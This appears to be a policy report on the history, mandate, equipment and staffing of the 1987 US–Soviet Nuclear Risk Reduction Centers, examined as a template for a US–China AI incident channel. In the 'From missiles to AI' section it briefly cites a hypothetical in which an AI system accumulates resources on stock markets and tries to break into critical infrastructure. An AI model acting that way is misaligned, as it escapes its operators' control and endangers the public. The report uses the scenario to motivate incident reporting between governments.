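# The 1987 Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a Template for a US–China AI Incident Channel

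## What the centers are and why they are discussed for AI

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are two government offices, one in Washington and one in Moscow, that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up on September 15, 1987. Their staff exchange routine messages about weapons every day and can send an urgent message over the same link when something unexpected happens. A hotline, by contrast, is a direct line that national leaders or senior military commanders use in a crisis and that technicians only test the rest of the time. The centers are now discussed as a possible model for a line between the United States and China about accidents involving artificial intelligence.

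Both centers began work on April 1, 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defense, where the Russian center remains. Much of what they send is routine, typically the date of a missile test or notice of an inspection. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement … on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* says their main function is to exchange information under arms control treaties and similar agreements, and that the two governments did not intend them to manage crises. That was a narrower role than the one Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed a few years earlier.

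By 2023, the American office had expanded its exchanges to include over 50 partners besides Russia, under 13 agreements, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Operators at both ends tested the Washington–Moscow link every two hours. The US government renamed its office the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021 because much of its work by then had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

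### The 1963 hotline

Washington and Moscow already had a direct line when they created the centers. They set it up after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war. During the crisis, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had to write to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that Kennedy and his advisers at one point had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. The idea of a direct link had existed since at least 1958 but had made no progress before the crisis. American diplomats proposed a link in December 1962, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed a memorandum on June 20.

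The line carried text between teleprinters, machines that print out typed messages sent over a wire, and was never a red telephone. The American end was in the Pentagon. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and each side translated what it received. The Arms Control Association explains in *Hotline Agreements* that text was chosen over voice because leaders on the telephone would have depended on rapid translation, whereas a written message gave them time to read carefully before answering. The first transmission, on August 30, 1963, was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter, followed by the numerals. Operators tested the line every day from then on. The two governments later added satellite circuits, fax machines and, in 2008,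 email, but it remains a line for heads of government.

The *Memorandum of Understanding … Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) opens with the words "For use in time of emergency". It required each government to keep the link working continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its own head of government, but it did not oblige either leader to send one. The Americans had wanted it that way. In their December 1962 proposal, from which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quotes in *Hot Line Agreements*, they saw no need to list in advance the situations in which leaders might use the link. Their example of an emergency was a military crisis that appeared to threaten one of the two countries directly and was moving too fast for normal consultation.

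Leaders have used the hotline sparingly and for whatever purpose suited them. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages, and the Americans used some of them to explain what their fleet was doing in the Mediterranean. The Soviets also used the line to warn of a clash that would end in "grave catastrophe", and President Lyndon Johnson responded by ordering the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller judges that the hotline intensified the crisis at this moment. He also points out that nobody used it in the tense weeks before the war began. Four years later, during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message that, by his own account, was meant to keep up the pressure on Moscow. Neither government has published a full list of the times it used the line, so any verdict rests on the few cases that participants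 have described or archives have released.

A hotline between leaders is poorly suited to telling the other side about a planned missile test. The people who need that information work in early-warning stations and defense ministries, far below the head of government who receives the message. Miller notes that the hotline is designed to bypass the normal policy process and can leave most of the government and the military out of the conversation for a time. Routine notices would also be too numerous for a president to read. New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, generated roughly 2,000 a year, by the count that Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained from the American center. The Americans had also worried in 1962 that using the link for other business would make it less effective in an emergency.

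Yet the two governments had started making commitments to send such notices. In a September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, they promised to warn each other of certain missile launches, and Miller describes the hotline as the intended route for notices of military activity that the other side might misread. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea added another kind of launch notice. These two kinds of launch notice were the only messages that the 1987 agreement required the new centers to carry. The centers used equipment much like the hotline's, on separate circuits. In remarks reproduced by the American Presidency Project, President Ronald Reagan described the result as the first new direct channel between the two capitals since 1963.

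### Notifications and confidence-building measures

The centers mainly send notifications, which are messages in an agreed format that tell another state about events or facts an agreement requires to be reported. For example, a US–Soviet agreement of May 1988 covers missile launches. According to a summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians, in *Agreement … on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, each side must give the other at least 24 hours' notice of any strategic ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

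Suppose the US Navy plans to fire a test missile from a submarine on a Thursday. By Wednesday, an officer in Washington enters the date and the two areas in the agreed form and sends it. The Moscow center translates the form and passes it to the offices that need it. If a Russian radar crew then sees a missile rise from the stated area on the stated day, the crew already has an innocent explanation. Because these notices are routine, the crew would also have some reason to treat an unannounced launch differently.

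Negotiators settle most details of a notification in advance, including what triggers it, what it contains and how soon it must be sent. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe notifications as "in essence preauthorized", meaning that staff can send them without seeking senior approval each time. With a hotline, by contrast, a leader has to decide whether to send a message and what to write, usually when both decisions are hard.

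The centers can also carry messages that no treaty requires, which this report calls unscheduled messages. The 1987 agreement allows either side to send one at its own discretion, "as a display of good will" and to build confidence. Such messages let the centers help in an emergency, even though their routine work is mostly clerical and they are not crisis centers. The line is open, and the person on duty at the other end knows which officials to wake.

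The launch agreement is a confidence-building measure, a step that makes a state's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. Each side may test as many missiles as before, but it notifies the other first. Under another such measure, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 14 days' notice of major exercises involving heavy bombers. Miller adds that many people saw the hotline itself as a confidence-building measure, because building it showed each government that the other took the danger of accidental war seriously.

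Treaties that limit weapons also need notifications so that each party can check that the other is complying. The most important for the history of the centers are the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range and ended in 2019, and the START treaties. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range nuclear weapons and required frequent exchanges of data about them. These treaties generally obliged each side to declare what it had, report changes, and admit the other side's inspectors. According to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), notifications under New START covered events such as missile launches, flights by heavy bombers, inspections, and the production and elimination of weapons.

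The duty to report came mostly from other agreements. The brief 1987 text created two offices and a secure link between them, assigned them the launch notices that the parties already owed each other, and let the parties change the list of notices as they reached new agreements. The INF Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed less than three months later, gave the offices most of their work in the first year, and later treaties added more.

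### From missiles to AI

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behavior causes or threatens serious harm. This definition is broad, and proposals for reporting such incidents differ on what counts. Most would exclude an error that costs a company money, while nearly all would include an AI system breaking into another country's power grid, whether or not someone ordered it to.

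Two scenarios in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, illustrate what governments might need to tell each other. In one, an AI system is behaving in a way that the Chinese military could mistake for an attack, and the other side wants to tell China that the behavior is unintended. In the other, China learns that an advanced system built by a civilian laboratory in a third country has begun accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and is trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China and the United States might then have only minutes to act together.

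The designers of the nuclear centers would have recognized the military case, in which one state does something alarming, or appears to, and wants its rival to know that no attack is under way. The stock-market case is stranger because the dangerous system belongs to neither government, and the government that raises the alarm may know little about how the system works or what it will do next. A missile notice is much easier to write because the state sending it plans to fire the missile itself.

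In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described it in *Urgent* (2026) as a channel for "AI-related incidents", while the White House described it as one for "super intelligence" incidents. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or what would happen after one, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*.

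The two governments could therefore still build either a hotline or something closer to a center. Some commentators have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Others put more weight on routine. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing in the full title of *Before the first AI crisis*. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope, and want the two governments to develop their channels before a crisis makes them necessary. Their main precedent is a US–China arrangement on safety at sea, but the reasoning is close to the case for the nuclear centers. People who deal with each other every week know whom to contact and what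 a normal message looks like, and they find out early if the line is broken.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the center model would work for any agreement that involves exchanging data and notifications, and they suggest that China set up its own center for nuclear matters. They expect China to need some persuading, because its government is not used to routine communications without constant oversight by senior officials. But they point to a paper China submitted to nuclear talks in August 2023, in which it put preventing crises ahead of controlling them. An office that sends routine notices every day fits that principle better than an emergency telephone does.

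The nuclear centers had agreements to serve from the day they opened, and those agreements mostly covered things that governments did themselves, at known places and times. The United States and China have no treaty that limits AI systems or requires either country to report on them. Private companies also build most of the advanced AI systems, and a government may not hear about a failure until well after the company does. Copying the staffed office and the secure link would be easy enough, but their usefulness would depend on which features made the nuclear centers work and whether AI has equivalents.

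## How a proposed crisis center became a notification office, 1982–1987

The proposal for the centers began in 1982, when US Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson introduced an amendment to the annual defense bill. It required the Defense Department to evaluate several ideas for reducing the risk of a nuclear confrontation, including a "crisis control center". The US State Department later described the plan as a pair of centers, in Washington and Moscow, that would exchange information in normal times about ballistic missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, and give the two governments a dependable channel in a crisis. Five years after the amendment, little of this plan remained except the launch notices.

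### The Pentagon's objections and the Nunn–Warner group

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied to the amendment in April 1983. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), he recommended four other measures:

- a high-speed fax for the hotline
- a direct link between the two countries' militaries
- faster data links between each government and its embassy in the other's capital
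- an agreement among the world's nations to consult if terrorists caused a nuclear incident

Reagan accepted all four in May. Weinberger's department thought that a crisis center shared by many countries on neutral ground was infeasible and that a US–Soviet one was premature.

The Pentagon worried that the Soviets would use such a center to spy and to spread false information. It expected the center to become a "cumbersome, extra layer" that slowed decisions when speed mattered most. It also objected on political grounds that a standing crisis center would give Moscow a legitimate place to raise any crisis it liked, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse. In a Middle East war, for example, Washington might want to keep the Soviets out, which would be harder if the two countries had an office for discussing crises. The Pentagon left the idea open for later, writing that the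 two militaries might learn how to make a center safe enough if they first gained experience with a direct link.

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up their own Working Group on Nuclear Risk Reduction in late 1982. Its members included Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser; James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary; Bobby Inman, a retired admiral and former senior intelligence official; William Perry, who became defense secretary in the 1990s; and Barry Blechman, an arms control scholar.

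The group published its report on November 23, 1983. It praised the administration's four measures but thought they left out the "crucial political aspects" of controlling a crisis. The group believed better equipment would not help much unless both governments also made particular people and offices responsible for preventing a nuclear crisis. It proposed centers in Washington and Moscow that would watch 24 hours a day for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, with direct lines to each other and to their own political and military leaders. Each country would begin by posting liaison officers in the other's center, and the group hoped that Americans and Soviets would eventually staff the centers together.

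Scholars were working on similar designs. *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, a Stanford University paper, describes a design by Perry for two jointly staffed stations, which a Stanford group examined in June 1983. At Harvard, William Ury and Richard Smoke sent the government a report whose main recommendation was a "crisis control system", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Study Group At Law School Drafts Plan To Deter War*. Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh (2024), in *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures*, write that Ury and the political scientist Joseph Nye also thought the centers could host working groups to discuss what might set off a war neither side wanted and plan what to do about it.

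### The crises of autumn 1983

The Nunn–Warner group finished its report at a very tense time. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to shoot down incoming missiles, and Soviet leaders feared that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable to an American first strike. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines passenger jet, killing all 269 people on board. On September 26 the Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated five missile launches from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November NATO held a nuclear exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet officials took some of its communications as signs that a real strike was coming and raised the readiness of their forces.

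Gottemoeller and Zhukov place the group's report several months before these events and call it prescient. By the Senate committee's date, the report came out after all three. But the group could hardly have been responding to all of them, because only the loss of the airliner was public. Soviet authorities kept Petrov's false alarm secret, and until 1990 American intelligence agencies did not thoroughly investigate how frightened Moscow had been.

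It is also hard to show that the crises drove the Senate's next step. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the crises gave risk reduction new momentum and led Nunn and Warner to sponsor a resolution on the centers in 1984. But the Foreign Relations Committee's report on that resolution does not mention the airliner, Petrov or Able Archer. The committee's stated reasons were regional wars that could draw in both superpowers, state-sponsored terrorism, and strained US–Soviet relations, to which the shootdown of the airliner had certainly contributed.

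The crises may have had more effect on the people around the two leaders, and on Reagan himself. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts Able Archer among many events that inspired Reagan to seek better relations with Moscow. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Soviet Communist Party official, read a transcript of the American and Soviet foreign ministers arguing about the airliner. He wrote in his diary that one superpower leader's nervous breakdown could destroy the world in a few minutes. Chernyaev later became Gorbachev's chief foreign policy adviser.

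A center probably would have done little to help Petrov. The fault was in the Soviet warning system, so the Americans had nothing to report. Soviet officers could have asked Washington whether it had launched anything, but a government that really was attacking would also have said no. Able Archer is a better case for the senators' idea. Advance notice of the exercise could have helped Soviet analysts interpret the signals they were picking up, although they might not have believed the notice.

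### Senate Resolution 329

Nunn introduced Senate Resolution 329 on February 1, 1984, with Warner and three other senators. It urged Reagan to negotiate with the Soviet Union on nuclear risk reduction centers and suggested five things for the centers to do. Three concerned nuclear threats from third parties. The two governments would agree in advance on what to do if a third party used a nuclear weapon, stay in close contact during any such threat, and voluntarily share information about groups that might be trying to get nuclear weapons or materials. They would also explain military activities that the other side might misunderstand in a crisis, and hold a dialogue about nuclear doctrines, forces and activities.

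In a letter of April 3, the State Department said the administration preferred to explore the four measures already proposed more fully before adding another. It argued that they would do much of the work the resolution proposed for the centers. Those measures were not going especially well. Weinberger had reported "significant progress" on the hotline in January, but the Soviets had shown little enthusiasm for the direct military link or the embassy links. The Pentagon therefore looked unlikely to get a military link soon that it could learn from before trying a center.

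The Foreign Relations Committee approved the resolution on April 10 without objection, after amending it to say that both diplomatic and defense authorities should direct the centers. Senator Claiborne Pell, who proposed the change, expected the centers to handle very sensitive discussions and perhaps negotiations. He therefore wanted the American center under the secretary of state, with the most qualified people each department could send. Nunn's group had deliberately left open which department should be in charge, expecting negotiations within the government and with the Soviets to settle it. The American center did end up in the State Department, but it did not conduct the negotiations Pell had in mind.

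### The negotiations of 1985–1987

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, that experts from both countries should study the idea. By then it was an American proposal, which the State Department traces to consultations between the administration and Congress, particularly Nunn and Warner.

The most detailed plan, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Blechman and Krepon 1986), appeared soon after the summit. It proposed separate centers, each with its own national staff, which should start with "clearinghouse" work, meaning exchanging the information that arms control agreements already required. It also suggested that the centers host the yearly review of the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Later, the staffs could plan together for nuclear threats from terrorists. The two countries' foreign and defense ministers would meet every year to decide what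 the centers should work on.

Blechman and Krepon proposed only a supporting role for the centers in a crisis. If terrorists set off a nuclear device or somebody destroyed a civilian nuclear reactor, experts in the two centers could exchange technical information quickly while their leaders talked through diplomats or over the hotline. Blechman and Krepon thought it unwise to use the centers to settle the dispute itself. They accepted that the Soviets might use the centers to mislead the United States or learn secrets, much as the Pentagon had warned, but thought capable American officials could manage those risks. They also noted that Soviet commentators seemed unsure what the centers were for and distrusted American motives for proposing them.

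The two governments' experts met informally in Geneva on May 5–6 and August 25, 1986. At their Reykjavik summit in October, Reagan and Gorbachev said they were satisfied with the progress and agreed to start formal negotiations, which took place in Geneva on January 13 and May 3–4, 1987. The experts and negotiators met on only six days, though they presumably did a good deal of work in between. The two countries were also negotiating the much harder INF and START treaties during this period.

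The White House announced on May 5, 1987, that the negotiators had reached agreement. Ambassador Alexei Obukhov led the Soviet delegation. Robert Linhard, a special assistant to the president, and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, led the American one (Reagan Library, 1987). Perle's department had called a US–Soviet center premature four years earlier.

Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement in the White House Rose Garden on September 15. At the ceremony, Reagan said the centers would carry notices required by existing confidence-building measures and could help verify future arms treaties. He did not mention terrorism or give the centers any role in managing crises. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* reported that the negotiators had also explored having Soviets and Americans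 staff the centers together, but gave this up as impractical because each center would contain sensitive equipment, such as military communications.

### What the agreement left out

The table compares the functions that the senators and their working group wanted with what the 1987 agreement provides.

| Proposed function | In the 1987 agreement |
|---|---|
| Give notice of ballistic missile launches | Required, for launches that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already covered |
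| Exchange information on nuclear accidents | Not on the required list |
| Explain other military activities that the rival might misread | Optional, as an unscheduled message |
| Watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident | No such duty; each government staffs its center as it sees fit |
| Agree on procedures in case a third party uses a nuclear weapon | No provision |
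| Keep in close contact during a nuclear threat from a third party | No specific provision; unscheduled messages are possible |
| Share information on groups seeking nuclear weapons or materials | Optional, as an unscheduled message |
| Discuss nuclear doctrines, forces and activities | No provision; yearly meetings cover only the running of the centers |
| Post liaison officers and eventually staff the centers jointly | No provision; each government controls its own center |

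Some of these losses were smaller than they look. The agreement did not require a 24-hour watch, but the American center has always kept one. Its officers wait for messages, though, while the Nunn–Warner group wanted people who would look for trouble and recognize it early. An office of that kind would need intelligence reports, analysts to read them, and staff with enough standing to raise an alarm within their own government.

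Dropping joint planning for nuclear terrorism was a bigger loss. Either government could still send the other an unscheduled message about a stolen warhead. But the senators had wanted the two sides to work out beforehand who would do what in such a case, and a message sent after the theft cannot replace that plan.

### Who narrowed the mandate

Several American commentators blamed the Reagan administration, saying it had cut down the Nunn–Warner proposal to limit Congress's influence on the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite Blechman's 1988 article "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk" and a 1989 article by Mitchell Reiss.

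Gottemoeller and Zhukov found a different account in two declassified CIA reports on US–Soviet contacts, one from May 1986, shortly after the first expert meeting, and the other from June 1987, after the negotiations had ended. According to the reports, the American delegation proposed "various roles for such centers", including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted that the centers deal only with nuclear matters.

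The CIA reports are good evidence that the administration was not simply offering the minimum, but they explain only part of the result. A strictly nuclear remit would rule out notices about ordinary army maneuvers but still allow talks on nuclear doctrine or plans for responding to nuclear terrorism. Soviet priorities could explain some of the rest. Gottemoeller and Zhukov observe that Moscow was preoccupied with a direct war with the United States, while the Americans also worried about third parties. Soviet negotiators may therefore have seen little point in planning for terrorists, but the CIA reports, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe them, do not settle this.

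The Pentagon's 1983 objections are a better match for the functions the centers lacked. The Pentagon did not want a forum where Moscow could raise any crisis, and the agreement created none. It feared Soviet spying, and the two sides dropped joint staffing because of the sensitive equipment in the centers. It also feared an extra layer in decision-making, and the centers had no role in decisions. A Pentagon official and a White House aide jointly led the American delegation, so these worries would have carried weight in the talks. This explanation still puts much of the responsibility on the administration, but it does not assume a plan to keep Congress out.

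The evidence for a plan against Congress is weaker. The administration was reluctant in 1984, when Senators Nunn and Warner were pressing it to act, but it credited them once it had adopted the idea. The White House statement of May 1987 called them "particularly helpful", Reagan thanked them again at the signing, and both attended the opening of the American center in March 1988. These courtesies are only weak evidence against such a plan, because an administration that wanted control of the negotiations could have extended them too.

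The Reagan Library may hold records that could settle the matter. Its topic guide on the centers (2021) lists briefing books that the National Security Council and the Pentagon prepared in March 1986, two months before the first expert meeting, and seven folders on the meeting of May 1987. These may show which functions the Americans were told to propose and which to refuse. According to the guide, some folders may still have gaps because of secrecy and privacy rules. Until historians work through these records, the most likely explanation is that both governments removed functions. The Soviets kept out non-nuclear activities, and American worries about security and Soviet meddling were probably a major reason the centers got no crisis role.

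### Whether the narrowing was a loss

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the agreement kept the core of the Nunn–Warner plan, noting that Blechman and Krepon had expected "most of the [proposed] centers' activities" to be technical and to take place before any crisis. The 1986 study did say this, yet Blechman was disappointed two years later, probably because he and Krepon had treated the clearinghouse as a beginning. In their plan, ministers would have met every year to give the centers new work, and joint planning on terrorism would have followed. The 1987 agreement created the clearinghouse and left room for more notices, but it had no comparable way to add a dialogue or a planning staff.

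The National Academy of Sciences also favored a preventive role. In a 1987 report on crisis management that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, it judged that the centers "might function more effectively for crisis avoidance" than for managing a crisis. This seems right, because leaders in an emergency rely on advisers they know and want to control every word that goes to the other side. They would be unlikely to hand much of the work to an office of technical specialists, though they can safely leave routine notices to it.

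The narrow role probably also helped the centers survive. Governments often break off talks to show displeasure, and a center that hosted discussions of nuclear doctrine would have been an obvious one to suspend. Military dialogues between the United States and China were on indefinite hold when Witherspoon and colleagues wrote. By contrast, the Washington–Moscow link stayed open after Russia suspended New START in February 2023. Stopping launch notices makes a weaker political statement and deprives a government of information it wants. Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that the limited function helped the centers take on new agreements and partners. No center with the wider mandate ever existed, so nobody can be certain it would have fared worse.

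Even so, Gottemoeller and Zhukov would like to restore part of the original plan. They suggest that centers in all five officially recognized nuclear powers, including China, could support a continuing dialogue on doctrines and forces, as the Nunn–Warner group wanted in 1983. That would bring back the risk that a quarrel over the dialogue interrupts the notices. The two governments could avoid this risk by holding the talks elsewhere, which the 1987 agreement has never prevented.

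## The link, the staff and the handling of a message

The agreement Shultz and Shevardnadze signed has seven short articles and two protocols, and its longest part covers fax machines. The preamble states the goal of reducing and eventually eliminating the risk of nuclear war, particularly war started by "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that the designers did not build the centers to handle deliberate threats.

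### The seven articles and Protocol I

Under Articles 1 and 4 of the text that the State Department published, each government sets up and controls its own center in its capital and staffs it as it thinks appropriate, provided that the center functions normally. The articles do not specify the number of officers, their ranks or working hours. Articles 2 and 3 require the governments to send certain notices through the centers and to build a fax link between them.

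Under Article 5, representatives of the two centers meet at least once a year to discuss how the centers are working. Article 6 leaves each side's duties under other agreements unchanged, so a government that owed a launch notice under the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents would still have to give it if the link failed. Article 7 put the agreement into force on the day of signing and set no end date, though either government may leave on 12 months' written notice. The centers therefore did not depend on any one treaty, and the agreement on them continued after the INF Treaty ended in 2019.

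Protocol I covers what passes through the centers. Besides the two kinds of launch notice and the clause on unscheduled messages, it has two provisions that affect daily work. The parties must agree on the scope and format of the information they send, and they must keep both the messages and the procedures for sending them confidential unless they decide otherwise. The rules are public. Friedersdorf (1988), in *Letter dated 8 March 1988 addressed to the President of the Conference*, asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, to issue the full text as an official document. Outsiders know much less about the messages, except those officials have chosen to release.

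### Circuits, encryption and keyboards

Protocol II called for a link made up of two satellite circuits, one through Intelsat, an international satellite organization, and one through Statsionar, a Soviet system. If one failed, the operators could use the other. Each circuit had to carry 4,800 bits per second in both directions at once. The fax machines at the two ends had to be the same make and model. They followed the ordinary office standard of the time, which sends a page in about a minute.

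The negotiators specified the same type of equipment and maintenance procedures as the hotline, which probably helps explain why the formal talks took only three days. The United States supplied the machines, encryption devices and spare parts, and the Soviet Union paid for what it received. Each side installed, ran and repaired its own terminal. Technical experts from both countries were to work out how to divide the remaining costs.

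To encrypt a message, a microprocessor at the sending end combined the digital text with random data from a 5¼-inch floppy disk, and the receiving end needed the same data to recover the message. Each government delivered the necessary keys to the other through its embassy. If operators use each stretch of random data only once, this method is a one-time pad, which nobody can break without a copy of the data. The protocol does not explicitly require this. The method suits two rivals because neither has to show the other the codes that protect its own secrets.

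The operators also had an "orderwire", a typed channel for coordinating the traffic. Before sending a fax, they could use it to agree on what would be sent and check that the other machine was ready. The orderwire ran over the same modem and circuit as the fax and used the same encryption. Each terminal had a screen, with Cyrillic and Latin keyboards, and a printer kept a paper record of everything the operators typed.

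The two governments have since replaced most of this equipment. In the 1990s they agreed to send scanned files instead of faxes, and the State Department expected the new terminals to be fully working in late 1995. In Bali on October 7, 2013, Secretary of State John Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, signed an amendment to the 1987 agreement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Centers of Attention*.

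Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign New Hotline Pact* reports that the amendment provided for encrypted digital lines, allowed the centers to use commercial channels and removed the wording about floppy disks. It describes the digital lines as a replacement for encrypted fax, but the centers had agreed to give up fax almost two decades earlier, so part of the amendment probably just updated the text to match the equipment. Officials had prepared the amendment for a Moscow summit planned for September 4. The summit did not take place, but the ministers signed the amendment a month later.

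By 2023 the lines to Moscow ran over satellites and undersea cables, and the American center had two back-up sites. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) describes the main site as a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department, where a handful of officers work at any time.

### Diplomats in Washington, soldiers in Moscow

The agreement let each government choose a host for its center, and one chose its foreign ministry and the other its defense ministry.

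A presidential directive of February 1988 explained how the American center would run. The State Department quotes its aim of providing a "permanent, rapid, reliable, and private means" of sending notifications. In the directive, the White House (1988) gave overall responsibility to a State Department official of assistant-secretary rank, whom the department would nominate and the president would approve. The first director, H. Allen Holmes, kept his job as assistant secretary for politico-military affairs, according to a White House (1988) statement in March.

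Under the directive, a staff director from the State Department, rather than Holmes, managed the office from day to day. The Defense Department provided the deputy staff director, preferably a senior military officer with relevant operational experience. Some proposals for an AI channel would copy this pairing.

The directive does not explain the pairing of a diplomat with a military officer, but its advantages are fairly clear. A diplomat can send messages on behalf of the whole government, while an officer who has worked with missiles or bombers can tell when a notice looks odd and knows whom to call in the Pentagon. The pairing also gave the Defense Department a place in an institution it had opposed a few years earlier.

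The White House also decided who would pay. The Defense Department paid for the deputy, and other agencies could lend officers on the same terms. The State Department had to reimburse the Defense Department for any technical help it requested with the link. It also had to train the staff and keep enough of them for a 24-hour watch.

By 2012, according to the U.S. State Department, Foreign Service officers, civil servants and technical support staff worked in the center. Communications officers from a separate bureau of the department operated its direct links to other governments, so the officers who handled the contents of messages did not have to.

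The Soviet center was more military than the American one and had a wider job. Its head was General Vladimir Medvedev of the strategic rocket forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that his center also managed inspections under the INF Treaty, at home and abroad. The United States created a separate body for that work within the Defense Department, the On-Site Inspection Agency. An inspection notice sent to Moscow therefore reached the office that would organize the visit, while the center in Washington had to pass such notices to another department.

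Moscow placed its center closer to the people who ran the missiles and radars, while Washington kept messages to a foreign government with the department that normally sends them. The agreement did not require the two countries to choose the same kind of host, and a message in an agreed format means the same thing at either center.

The Russian center is now the defense ministry's Treaty Compliance Directorate. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that Russia also uses it to exchange notices with China under 1996 and 1997 agreements that restrict military exercises and forces near the two countries' border. They could not establish whether China has a comparable office.

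### From the form to the reader

The American center sent its first treaty notice on April 6, 1988, five days after it opened, and received the first Soviet one on June 2. Thousands of later notices went through the same basic steps. The US Navy's submarine missile test, planned for a Thursday, can again serve as an example.

The information comes from the Navy, which knows when it will fire and where the missile should land. The center prepares the notice and coordinates it with the relevant parts of the government. Maloney (2024) explains in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China as a Risk Reduction* that START I required more details than the 1988 launch agreement, such as the radio frequencies on which the missile would broadcast its test data.

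An officer then enters the facts in the agreed format. New START's annex on notifications, which the Defense Department has published, shows how strict such a format can be. The officer must fill in every field unless it is marked "If Applicable". Where a form offers several options, the officer completes only the one that applies. If the notice changes information in an earlier one, the officer must cite the earlier notice in a reference field.

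Each notice also carries an identification code. In the made-up example ANC/SOA 12-0345/F10, ANC stands for the American National Center and SOA for the treaty. The number 12-0345 means that this is the 345th notice of 2012, and F10 means that it is written on form 10. A Russian officer can tell what kind of message has arrived before reading it. If number 346 arrives and number 345 has not, the officer knows that a notice is missing.

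Next, the operator encrypts the form and transmits it. In the original system, the operator would first have typed a line or two to Moscow over the orderwire. Washington sends in English and Moscow in Russian, as on the hotline, so each government controls its own wording and the receiver bears the risk of a bad translation. The fixed fields keep that risk small because dates and coordinates hardly need translating.

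The operators confirm that a message has arrived. Protocol II does not prescribe a formal receipt, but it adopts the hotline's operating procedures as a starting point, and the orderwire let an operator report a missing or unreadable page at once. Confirming arrival commits nobody to anything, so the Moscow operator can confirm that the form arrived without accepting that the launch is harmless, which is for other people to judge.

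The receiving center immediately translates the notice and distributes it to the agencies that need it. In 2012, American officers translated incoming notices from Russian, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Hammer reports that by 2023 the center was experimenting with machine translation, in case it could not staff every language it might need around the clock. Many experts were then suggesting a similar line with Beijing.

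Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that a government needs someone to quickly pick up each message, process it and pass it to the responsible agencies. They suggest that researchers measure how long routine messages take to be translated and distributed. That would be a good test of the office, but they add that any reduction in risk depends on who reads the messages and how those readers react. For example, even a perfectly translated launch notice is of little use if the radar crew tracking the missile hasn't received it.

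Besides treaty notices, the two centers exchange service messages about maintenance and test the link every two hours. The tests add up to about 4,400 a year, roughly twice the number of notices that New START generated. They involve human contact, so they show that the circuit works and, unlike a purely automatic signal, that somebody is awake at the other end and can use the equipment. Hammer saw the messages arriving on large monitors in a mixture of Russian and "uneven English".

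### Why staff can send notices without asking

The launch agreement already requires Washington to notify Moscow of the Thursday launch and sets the deadline, so the notice is preauthorized. The officer in Washington has to get the facts right and send the notice on time, but has no policy decisions to make.

Requiring a senior official to approve each notice would invite the arguments that advisers may have over a hotline message, about its tone, what it reveals and whether silence would be better. It would also give every notice a political meaning, because Moscow might wonder why a particular one came late, or why it came at all.

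Preauthorization depends on a clear trigger. A missile launch is easy to recognize, and the government planning it knows days ahead. A duty officer who had to judge whether an event was serious or suspicious enough to report would probably call a superior, and much of the advantage of preauthorization would disappear.

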